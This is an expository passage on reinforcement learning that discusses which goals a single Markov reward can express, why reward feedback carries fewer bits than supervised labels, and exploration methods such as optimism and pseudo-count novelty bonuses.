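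### Preferences about what never happens

In another example from Abel and colleagues, the robot stays in the left room forever, but the designer accepts it only if it would press red in the right room. A robot that would press blue there produces the same histories, so every reward gives both robots the same value. Like the wish about a guard robot in a fire that never breaks out, this goal falls outside Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, so it breaks none of their axioms. Adding more rewards does not help, and Miura excludes such goals from the start.

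A designer who cares about the right room can start some training episodes there so that the robot gets practice in it. This takes training time, and the robot may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble those episodes.

Other goals concern what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent can obey without ever returning, so a history of its actions does not show whether it obeyed. In any one known environment, the designer can work out which states have no way back and penalize them, but that list may become wrong if the environment changes, for example if someone locks a door. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment, unless the goal does not actually depend on what the agent could do. Linear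 temporal logic has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what happens along one path. Computation tree logic, a branching version, can also describe paths the agent could have taken.

### Limits on an average

Suppose a delivery van can take the main road or a shortcut, and each trip gets one score for speed and another for safety margin. The main road scores 0 for speed and 1 for margin, and the shortcut scores 2 for speed and −1 for margin. The designer wants the highest average speed with an average margin of at least 0, and prefers any policy that meets this limit to any that does not. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example with two actions to show that such a goal can break both independence and continuity.

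We can test independence by comparing the two routes, then mixing each of them half and half with the main road. Before mixing, the main road is better because the shortcut breaks the limit. After mixing, the main road still scores (0, 1), but the shortcut now averages (1, 0), which meets the limit and is faster. The preference reverses even though both routes were mixed with the main road in the same proportion.

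To test continuity, consider three routes that score (2, 0), (1, 0) and (3, −1). The designer ranks them in that order, from best to worst, because the third breaks the limit. The axiom requires some mixture of the first and third routes to be exactly as good as the second, but no mixture is. Any chance of taking the third route, however small, brings the average margin below 0 and makes the mixture worse than the second route. With no chance of it, the van always takes the first route, which is better than the second.

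With the original two routes, the best policy is to take the shortcut on half the trips. As in rock-paper-scissors, no choice of rewards for the two routes can make that mixture score higher than both routes taken alone. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) makes the general point that the best policies for a constrained goal may all be random, whereas a goal that can be written as a reward always has a best policy without randomness.

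*Constrained optimization* fixes this by keeping the two scores separate. A common method maximizes speed plus $\lambda$ times margin, raising $\lambda$ when the average margin is too low and lowering it when the margin is higher than required. Here the main road earns $\lambda$ and the shortcut earns $2 - \lambda$. It is best to always take the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always take the main road when $\lambda$ is above 1, while at exactly 1 every mixture earns the same. No fixed $\lambda$ singles out the right mixture, so the method also has to control the mixture itself.

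A limit on an average also allows half of all trips to have a negative margin. A designer may instead require that no trip ever has one. Taken literally, that goal breaks independence too, because it treats one violation in a million trips as no better than a violation on every trip. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues suggest minimizing the average shortfall below the limit, which is zero exactly when violations never happen (*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, 2025). An ordinary reward can express this objective if the state includes the running total. If some violations are unavoidable, though, the average shortfall treats one large violation as equal to many small ones with the same total, which may not match the designer's preferences.

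### Risk

A goal that penalizes variability can make the best action depend on earlier luck. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely and the goal is to maximize the total's mean minus $\lambda$ times its variance.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
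|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| Choose the opposite of the chance payment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing the opposite is best once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. An agent that doesn't know the first payment cannot follow this policy, and choosing at random does not help, because it adds variance. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information, here the first payment, to the state. A reward of 1 for choosing the opposite then makes that policy optimal.

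This repair gives the correct best policy but not the designer's full ranking, because the goal also violates independence. A certain 2 scores higher than a certain 0. If each is mixed half and half with a certain 0, the first becomes a coin flip between 0 and 2, which scores $1 - \lambda$, while the second still scores 0. For any $\lambda$ above 1, the goal therefore ranks a certain 0 above a gamble that never gives less than 0 and gives 2 half the time. A designer who notices this may decide to change the goal.

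A better-behaved way to express caution is to maximize the average of a function $f$ of the total, chosen so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Such a goal satisfies the first four axioms but can violate the fifth. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the original states can reproduce any of the standard functions of this kind. This is because the value of the next unit depends on how much the agent already has, which the state does not record. Their proof considers all conceivable sequences of states. If only one path leads to each state in an environment, the state reveals the history and this obstacle does not arise.

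Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total the *stock* and add it to the state. Without discounting, the reward for a step that changes the stock from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$r = f(c') - f(c).$$

The rewards add up to the change in $f$ over the whole episode. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, they use $f(c) = -|c|$ and start the stock at −3. Each of the first three apples then gives a reward of 1, and a fourth gives −1. The same trained agent collects two apples if its stock starts at −2. They also trained a single agent to reach different scores in the video game Pong, with the initial stock setting the target score.

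They prove that this conversion works only for goals that are averages of a function of the total, and that discounting further limits which functions work. This rules out the variance penalty and also a common measure of risk, the average of the worst share of outcomes. If that share is half, a certain 0 scores 0 and a coin flip between −1 and 2 scores −1, so the certain 0 is preferred. Mixing each option half and half with a certain 2 changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, which reverses the preference and violates independence.

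A designer can still find the best policy for this measure by setting a threshold and penalizing only shortfalls below it, but must repeat the process for other thresholds and use a larger state.

### Several objectives and incomparable values

Bowling and colleagues describe an automated taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A designer might score each of these separately and rank policies by some combination of the scores. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of the scores. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a ranking that gives safety absolute priority, one based on how many targets the taxi meets, or one based on whichever score is lowest.

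A pump that supplies one of two villages each day shows why the last of these fails. Suppose the goal is to make the smaller of the two average supplies as large as possible. Sending the water to the same village every day scores 0, and choosing the village by a coin flip each day scores 0.5. As with the van, no weighted sum can make the coin flip better than both alternatives.

Some critics deny that values such as justice and mercy have a common scale. If they are right, the completeness axiom fails. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Values could still be compared once someone specifies the respect, and a designer's purpose often does so. A taxi company can decide how much delay it will accept for a given reduction in accidents without ranking safety and punctuality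 in the abstract. The objection is stronger for an agent with very broad responsibilities, because no single purpose settles the comparisons.

Silver and colleagues wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), where they dispute the view that methods for several objectives solve only special cases. Skalse and Abate's results support Silver and colleagues on weighted combinations, but support them on risk aversion only if the state contains enough history.

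A defender of single rewards can answer that an agent has to act, so its choices reveal a trade-off whether or not anyone wrote one down. The method of rewarding agreement with a fixed policy gives this argument some mathematical support. But one choice reveals very little about the trade-off. If the taxi uses an extra unit of energy to save five minutes, its choice shows only that five minutes are worth at least one unit of energy to it. Someone who cannot compare two options may also pick one arbitrarily today and the other tomorrow.

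Skalse and Abate argue that the whole ranking of policies also matters because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one. A reward that identifies the best policy but misranks the others can therefore lead training to a poor policy.

*Vector rewards* keep one number per objective, which postpones the decision about how to weight them. The learner can produce several policies, none better than another on every objective, and a person can choose among them. This suits a designer who finds it easier to judge finished policies than to set weights in advance. It takes more training, and an agent that must act without supervision still needs a rule for choosing a policy.

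### Biological drives and the meaning of a reward

Hamidi and Deacon apply the axioms to living things. They accept that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. But they object that a drive often works as a limit. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" has a constrained goal, which can violate the independence axiom just as the van's does.

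The argument depends on the budget limiting average risk. If the limit is instead a lethal level of dehydration, death ends the animal's rewards, and an ordinary reward can express this limit when the state includes the water level. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the goal of staying close to an ideal internal state can also be written as a reward if the agent tracks its distance from that state.

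Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that different dopamine neurons carry different signals. This is evidence about how brains learn, but a brain could use many signals to pursue a goal that one number can express.

They also argue that evolution violates the completeness axiom, because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. But the axiom concerns the preferences of whoever holds a goal, and grass and grasshoppers do not share a goal.

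In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own because the unit is arbitrary. On their account, a reward function means the preference between policies that it represents, so two different functions can mean the same thing, as an active and a passive sentence can. The notation still matters in practice. They note that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are similar goals, but the second is an easier starting point for a plan.

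Abel and Ho compare rewards with other notations, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic, by what each can express and how easily an algorithm can work with it. Markov rewards express less than these three but are convenient for computing values. They conjecture that every account of goals will turn out to describe some kind of preference.

### A wrong reward or no possible reward

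A trained agent may behave badly because the designer chose the wrong numbers, even though one reward could express the goal. Suppose a car gets 1 for a completed trip, −9 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then has a positive expected reward as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Raising the crash penalty from 9 to 999,999 lowers that threshold to one in a million.

Such mistakes can be large. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a review of published rewards for autonomous driving. Even under the most cautious of these rewards, a policy could count as acceptable while crashing 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the US.

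The designer can tell the two problems apart by listing the comparisons that the reward gets wrong and looking for new reward values, on the same states and actions, that correct them all. If such values exist, the old reward was a mistake. If every correction makes another comparison wrong, as in the two rooms, changing the values further will not help.

The way a reward fails often suggests the cause. If the designer approves of an action in one situation but not in another that looks identical to the agent, the state probably lacks some history. If a small change in one weight switches the behaviour from one extreme to the other, and no value in between produces the intended mixture, the goal probably includes a limit on an average.

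## How a reward differs from a correct answer

Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". A teacher could give it the right word, "Canberra", or let it choose a word and then score the choice. In *supervised learning*, the feedback is *instructive* because the learner gets the right answer, or label, regardless of what it would have chosen. A reward is *evaluative* because it rates only the action the learner took. A learner that receives a score of 0.7 cannot tell from it whether some other action would have earned 0.9.

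In the running examples, each choice has only two options, so a score for that choice gives the learner the same information as a label. With 100,000 options, a reward of 0 rules out only the chosen option and leaves 99,999.

### Two updates for one word

Suppose the model chooses from 100,000 words. The network gives each word $i$ a score $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

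Supervised training raises the log-probability of the right word, $y$. (This is the same as lowering the *cross-entropy*, $-\log p_y$.) It changes each score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = y] - p_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the right word and 0 for every other word. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, instead draws a word $a$ from the model's own probabilities, receives a reward $R$, and changes each score in proportion to

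$$R\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i = a] - p_i\big).$$

If all 100,000 words start out equally likely, one supervised update pushes the score of "Canberra" up by 0.99999 units and every other score down by 0.00001. REINFORCE makes the same update when it draws "Canberra", which happens on average once in 100,000 attempts. When it draws any other word, such as "teapot", the reward is 0 and no score changes. The average REINFORCE update is therefore the supervised update multiplied by $p_y$, the probability of drawing the correct word.

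Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from $R$. A wrong guess of "teapot" then lowers that word's score and raises all the others. But the score of the correct answer, "Canberra", rises no more than that of each of the 99,998 other wrong words, and the changes are tiny because the average reward is 0.00001.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the supervised update with the policy gradient for longer answers. The supervised update adds one term for each token of a supplied solution. The policy gradient adds the same kind of term for each token the model wrote itself, and multiplies all of them by the single reward for the whole answer.

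Training on a label can also make other acceptable answers less likely. If "big" and "large" would both fit a sentence and the demonstrator wrote "big", the supervised update lowers the probability of "large" along with that of the wrong words, whereas a reward can be given for either "big" or "large".

### Trying actions and living with the results

Barto notes that a reward rates only the chosen action, so the learner has to try other actions and compare their rewards. Suppose each press of button A has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and each press of button B has an 80% chance; otherwise the reward is 0. A learner tries each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average reward. There is a 10% chance that A gives 1 on its first press and B gives 0. A's average then stays above B's average of 0, so the learner never presses B again. A label identifying B as the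 better button would have prevented this.

The learner's policy also determines what data it receives. A music service that mistakenly stops recommending jazz stops receiving evidence about who likes jazz, so it may never correct the mistake. By contrast, a photo classifier that mistakes wolves for dogs still gets the same labeled photos of wolves on its next pass through the training set.

In tasks with several steps, an action affects both the immediate reward and what the learner sees next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this second effect as the main difference from the button problem. A chess program that loses its queen early spends the rest of the game practising in lost positions. As its openings improve, it reaches different middle-game positions, so some of what it learned earlier no longer applies.

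### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much each kind of feedback can teach. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the learner gave the right answer a probability of $p$, the label carries

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}.$$

A pass/fail reward carries, on average, at most the *entropy* of a result that comes up "pass" with probability $p$:

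$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

| Probability of the right answer | Bits in the label | Most bits in a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A reward carries little information at low pass rates because failure is the expected result. Reward looks even worse compared with a correct answer if each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the usual scaling trends for language models suggest. Going from a pass rate of 1/100,000 to 1/10 takes four such improvements, and the reward carries less than half a bit per attempt throughout.

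A reward can't be more informative than a label, because anyone who has the label can work out whether the guess was right. The last row seems to show otherwise because the two formulas measure different things. The first measures the surprise in one particular label, and the second is an average over passes and failures. Suppose a learner is 90% sure of an answer, and that confidence is accurate. Nine times in ten the label confirms the answer and carries 0.15 bits, and one time in ten it names a different answer and carries at least 3.3 bits. On average, the label carries at least 0.47 bits, which is at least as much as the reward carries.

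*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a toy experiment in which a small network had to memorize one number out of 10, 100 or 500. With labels, it needed 2 episodes in every case. With a pass/fail reward, it needed 19, 129 and 599, a little more than the 10, 100 and 500 that random guessing takes on average. A third version rewarded the network for being close to the target. This reward should carry more information, but the training method made poor use of it, and the network took 7,004 episodes for 10 numbers and never finished for 100 or 500.

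Each bit of information takes even more computation to obtain with language models, because they must write a long answer before they get a reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict each next token of existing text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 when it is well into its training. A reasoning model that writes over 10,000 tokens before a pass/fail reward gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, where an attempt might take a million tokens, it gets below a millionth of a bit per token. The essay concludes that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour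 of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

The essay presents these as upper limits on what a model could learn. It adds that partial scores could raise the limit for reward and that much internet text is barely worth learning. To explain why reasoning models succeed despite this estimate, it hypothesizes that reward training produces deep skill in the tasks it covers but less of the unplanned breadth that pre-training gave. Later models are not a clean test of this because developers combine both kinds of training.

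### Can a tiny update hold what reward teaches?

If reward supplies so few bits, storing them should take very little capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with adapters, which leave a network's weights fixed and train a small addition to each weight matrix. An adapter's *rank* sets its size, and the smallest rank is 1.

In supervised training, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In policy-gradient training on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full training. The lab had predicted this by comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the size of the adapter. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 rewards, and so at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the lab used has about 3 million parameters.

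The reason for the limit of one bit per attempt lies in the form of the update. It multiplies a direction $S$, which says how to make the rollout more likely, by the estimated advantage $\hat A$. The direction depends on the policy and the rollout, and anyone could compute it without knowing which answers earn a reward. Everything the update reveals about the reward function $r$ must therefore come through $\hat A$:

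$$I(S\hat A;\, r \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; I(\hat A;\, r \mid S, \text{history}) \;\le\; h(\hat A).$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, and $h$ is again entropy. An advantage that can take only two values has an entropy of at most one bit. If no attempt succeeds, the advantage is always the same and its entropy is zero.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers, only 13, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model solved 76% of a set of school-level word problems. Policy-gradient training raised this to 91%, and supervised training raised it to 83%. With 120 trained numbers, policy-gradient training reached 95% and supervised training 84%. The experiment covers only mathematics, and Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris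 and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

That suggestion weakens the link between small adapters and few bits. If a small change can bring out an ability, a small adapter should be enough however informative the signal is. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford student project, by training one small Qwen model with a reward for the final answer, for each reasoning step, or for each token. If bits determined the necessary size, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters. Rank 1 matched full training with all three, scoring 55.0% against 55.3% with final-answer rewards and 42.7% against 42.0% with per-token rewards. Training with step rewards later collapsed, so that comparison uses each run's peak. Each run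 had only 1,600 rollouts, and a longer run with dense rewards might still need more than a rank-1 adapter. But the success of small adapters is at best weak evidence about how many bits a network has absorbed.

### Fewer bits about the right thing

Many of the bits in a label are irrelevant to the task. For example, supervised training on a worked solution to an equation adjusts the network to predict the choice between "so" and "therefore", although the answer does not depend on it. A pass/fail reward carries far less information, but all of it is about success, so it can improve performance on the task more than a label containing many more bits.

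Morris and colleagues explain their result by arguing that, across repeated attempts at a problem, features that matter to the answer correlate with the reward while the others average out. A single demonstration doesn't show which features matter, so the network has to store everything in it. Their comparison does not isolate this cause, because the supervised runs also differed in using solutions that the model had not written.

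The size of the gains supports the argument that reward works quickly when a network is already close to the behaviour it needs. In Gernitis's final-answer runs, accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with at most 1,600 bits of reward. No one could teach a network English with that many bits, which is also consistent with the argument. So the low bit count still limits what reward can teach from scratch, even if it is a poor guide to a strong model's next improvement.

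Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions does not separate the two explanations. This method computes a loss on every token, as pre-training does, but the tokens add no information about the task because the model wrote them itself. The only new information is which solutions passed, and a policy gradient receives that too. So if fine-tuning does worse than a policy gradient, the result does not show that extra bits were aimed at the wrong objective.

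*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relationship exact. Let $p$ be the pass rate on a problem and $S_i$ the direction that makes attempt $i$ more likely. The gradient of $\log p$ equals the average of $S_i$ over successful attempts. With $N$ attempts, of which $K$ succeed, and with $r_i = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the two estimates are

$$\text{REINFORCE: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i, \qquad \text{average over successes: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i.$$

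On any one problem, REINFORCE and averaging over successes update the model in the same direction, but they weight problems differently. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed on an easy problem and 1 of 16 on a hard one, REINFORCE gives the easy problem eight times the total weight of the hard one, while averaging over successes gives the two equal weight.

The difference had a large effect in an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on the labels improved steadily. A network trained with REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the right category, made no meaningful progress from its low starting pass rate, even with a very large number of guesses per photograph. Training with the average over successes, with a baseline subtracted, came close to the label-trained network's performance when there were enough guesses. This method used the same right-or-wrong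 feedback as REINFORCE, so the limited information in that feedback cannot fully explain REINFORCE's failure.

On mathematics problems, the same method matched or beat GRPO on four test sets, so learning from a model's own successes is not inherently worse than a policy gradient. It may become worse when the solutions come from an earlier version of the model. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* draws new attempts after every update, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often reuses a fixed set. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a related problem. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own answers made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that this may happen because each finite batch differs slightly by chance from the model's usual output, so training changes the model until the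 old answers no longer match what it would write. Those answers had not been selected for correctness, so the experiment shows the danger of drift but does not measure the value of learning from successes.

### What the learner can infer from observations

The one-bit limit applies to what a policy-gradient update can learn from the outcome, but an episode can contain much more information than its outcome. Suppose that in the all-or-nothing task a lamp turns red after each wrong choice and the reward is unchanged. For a coin-flipper, the reward still carries at most 0.011 bits per episode. But a learner that knows what the lamp means can work out all ten right choices, or 10 bits, from one failed episode. REINFORCE without a baseline would learn nothing from the same episode, because the reward was 0.

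Real tasks provide a lot of information besides the reward. A program that fails its tests prints an error message, and a robot that never finds the exit still sees where the walls are. *LoRA Without Regret* acknowledges that the limit on what can be learned from each attempt may apply only to policy gradients. Algorithms that build a model of the environment by learning to predict their observations could learn much more from each attempt. They still need a reward or some other statement of the goal, since a perfect map of a maze does not show which exit the designer wants.

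### Going beyond the demonstrator

A learner trained on labels can learn only what someone can demonstrate. If every demonstration of a maze takes 40 steps and a 30-step route exists, a learner that copies perfectly takes 40. With a reward of −1 per step, a learner that happens to find the shorter route will learn to prefer it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points to DeepMind's game-playing agents, which improved through the range of human ability in Go and Atari games without slowing down. The initiative expects a model that learns by copying people to slow down near the top of that range.

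A learner that trains on reward also practises in the situations its own mistakes create. A learner that copies demonstrations sees only the situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and that after one mistake it is lost and gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step $k$ spoils the remaining $H - k + 1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

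$$\varepsilon\,\big(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about 5 wrong steps in an episode of 100 and, after a small correction for episodes with more than one chance to go wrong, about 19 in an episode of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, a problem known as *compounding errors*. A learner that could recover at once would take only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps on average.

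The quadratic growth is a worst case that assumes the learner cannot recover from mistakes and that $\varepsilon$ stays the same as episodes get longer. The first assumption does not hold in the total-score task, where a wrong choice has no effect on later ones, so errors do not compound. The second can fail if the network applies one rule at every step, because demonstrations that are twice as long then contain twice as many examples of the rule. The error rate per step may then halve, and the expected damage would grow only in proportion to the length. Long episodes alone are therefore not a reason to reject imitation. It matters more whether the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

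### Dense feedback on the learner's own attempts

A method called *on-policy distillation* combines practice on the learner's own attempts with feedback at every step. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. For token $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

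If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.4. The average reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the two models agree completely.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of how per-token penalties locate a mistake. A student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and it got the answer wrong because it treated the question as arithmetic. The penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the earlier tokens. A pass/fail reward would have penalized every token equally.

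To measure the effect of density, the lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model over 70 updates with a reward for correct final answers. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's score in under 10 updates and with 50 to 100 times less computation. Both runs started from the same network, used the same size of adapter and learned from their own attempts.

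This experiment comes closest to changing only the density of the signal, but the first run had to discover a good policy, while the second received token-by-token guidance from a model that already had one. The lab describes reinforcement learning as spending most of its computation on search. Part of the reduction in computation also came from shorter attempts and smaller batches, which denser feedback made possible. The experiment shows that dense feedback passes on a known policy very efficiently, but not how quickly it would find a new one.

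In Gernitis's runs, however, the sparser reward gave the better final result. After the same number of updates, the model with final-answer rewards reached 52%, and the one with a reward per token reached 43%. The final-answer rewards did better because they measured the same thing as the test, while the token rewards measured resemblance to a teacher whose solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens, twice the length the student could write.

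Developers have nonetheless adopted on-policy distillation widely. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the language models whose developers report using it or a similar method. A Qwen3 model trained this way scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% for one trained by reinforcement learning for 17,920 hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method succeeds only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's training has not already covered, so a teacher's higher score is not enough on its own.

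### Signs in the training log

A designer can use the entropy formula to calculate the most information a reward could have provided. In a run of 10,000 attempts with a pass rate of 1/1,000, the outcomes provide at most about 114 bits. If performance is not improving in such a run, labels, a teacher or easier problems are likely to help more than a different learning rate.

When a learner's errors compound, its error rate on held-out demonstrations is low, but it fails when it acts by itself, and its mistakes cluster after the first one. To confirm the cause, the designer can start some attempts from states partway through a demonstration and others from states the learner reached after a mistake. If the learner succeeds from the demonstrator's states but fails from its own, even though an expert could recover from them, it needs practice or corrections in the states its mistakes lead to.

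## Estimating whether the learner will ever meet a reward

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a learner waits $1/p$ attempts on average for its first success. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

In the all-or-nothing task with ten choices, a learner that flips a coin for each choice takes 1,024 episodes on average to get its first reward. It needs about 3,070 episodes to have a 95% chance of at least one reward. With twenty choices, the average wait is about a million episodes. If each episode takes a robot one minute, the average wait is about 17 hours for ten choices and two years for twenty.

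The wait falls quickly as the learner gets better at each choice. If it is right with probability $q$ at every step, its pass rate is $q^H$:

| Chance of each right choice | 10 choices | 20 choices | 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in $10^{15}$ |
| 0.7 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 56 million |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

A policy-gradient learner does not improve before its first reward, because REINFORCE makes no update while every reward is 0, with or without a baseline. After 1,000 failures, the policy and its chance of success on the next attempt are the same as at the start.

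The first success can abruptly increase the pass rate. If learning from it raises the probability of each right choice from 0.5 to 0.6, the pass rate goes from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 165, and the next success comes about six times sooner. The reward curve therefore tends to stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

A designer can estimate a very low pass rate without waiting for a success by splitting the task into stages. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, do this for the first key in a video game, writing the chance of getting it as the product of the chances of climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, and so on. If each of five stages succeeds one time in ten, the whole task succeeds one time in 100,000. The designer can roughly estimate that rate from 100 attempts at each stage, or 500 in all, if attempts can start partway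 through the task.

### Deep Sea

Random actions are often a very slow way to find a reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a problem called Deep Sea. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the boat reaches it only by going right at all $N$ steps. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. The agent has two actions, but which one moves the boat right varies from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn this for each cell.

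The most common approach to exploration is *dithering*, in which the agent follows its current best guess but sometimes acts at random. Until the agent first opens the chest, the chest's expected value is zero and moving right carries a penalty, so the best guess is to stay away. Only random actions take the boat towards the chest, and reaching it takes about $2^N$ episodes in expectation. An agent that explores only when the next step will teach it something does even worse. Once it knows what the buttons do in the first cell, it has no reason to move right from that cell, and it is unlikely ever to reach the chest.

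An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how and guesses in the first unfamiliar cell. Each wrong guess reveals which button goes right in that cell, so the agent needs at most about $N$ episodes, and about half as many on average. For $N = 50$, the average is about 25 episodes instead of $10^{15}$.

Osband and colleagues' own method draws one plausible set of values at random before each episode and acts on it until the end, because an agent that drew a new set at every step would keep turning back. About half of the draws imply that there is treasure, so the agent can expect to learn the best policy within $2N$ episodes. The method is more practical than optimism because random draws are easier to compute when a neural network estimates the values.

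These methods work because the boat's position shows how far it has got. In the all-or-nothing task, the learner sees no difference between nine right choices and none. A learner that never repeats a failed sequence still needs about 512 episodes on average, half as many as one that chooses by coin flip. Directed exploration therefore needs observations that reveal progress, even if the reward does not.

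### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of exploration in a larger environment is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a moving skull. Lintunen and Machado (2026) report in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that this takes about 70 correct decisions. Salimans and Chen found that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

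*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, the DeepMind program that learned many other Atari games from screen images, scored 0 after 200 million frames. The long wait for a reward may not fully explain this. At the usual four frames per decision, random play of that length would find the key about 100 times. DQN mostly follows its value estimates, so it may have found the key less often. But later programs reliably reached about 2,500 points without a special exploration method, which suggests that DQN also learned poorly from rare successes.

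In 2016, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Counting visits is easy in a small maze, but a game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice. They therefore trained a model to estimate the probability of each screen. If that probability is $\rho$ before the model sees the screen again and $\rho'$ afterwards, the *pseudo-count* is

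$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}.$$

If the probability assigned to a screen rises from 1/100 to 2/101 after one more visit, its pseudo-count is exactly 1. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. An agent trained with this bonus consistently got through 15 rooms.

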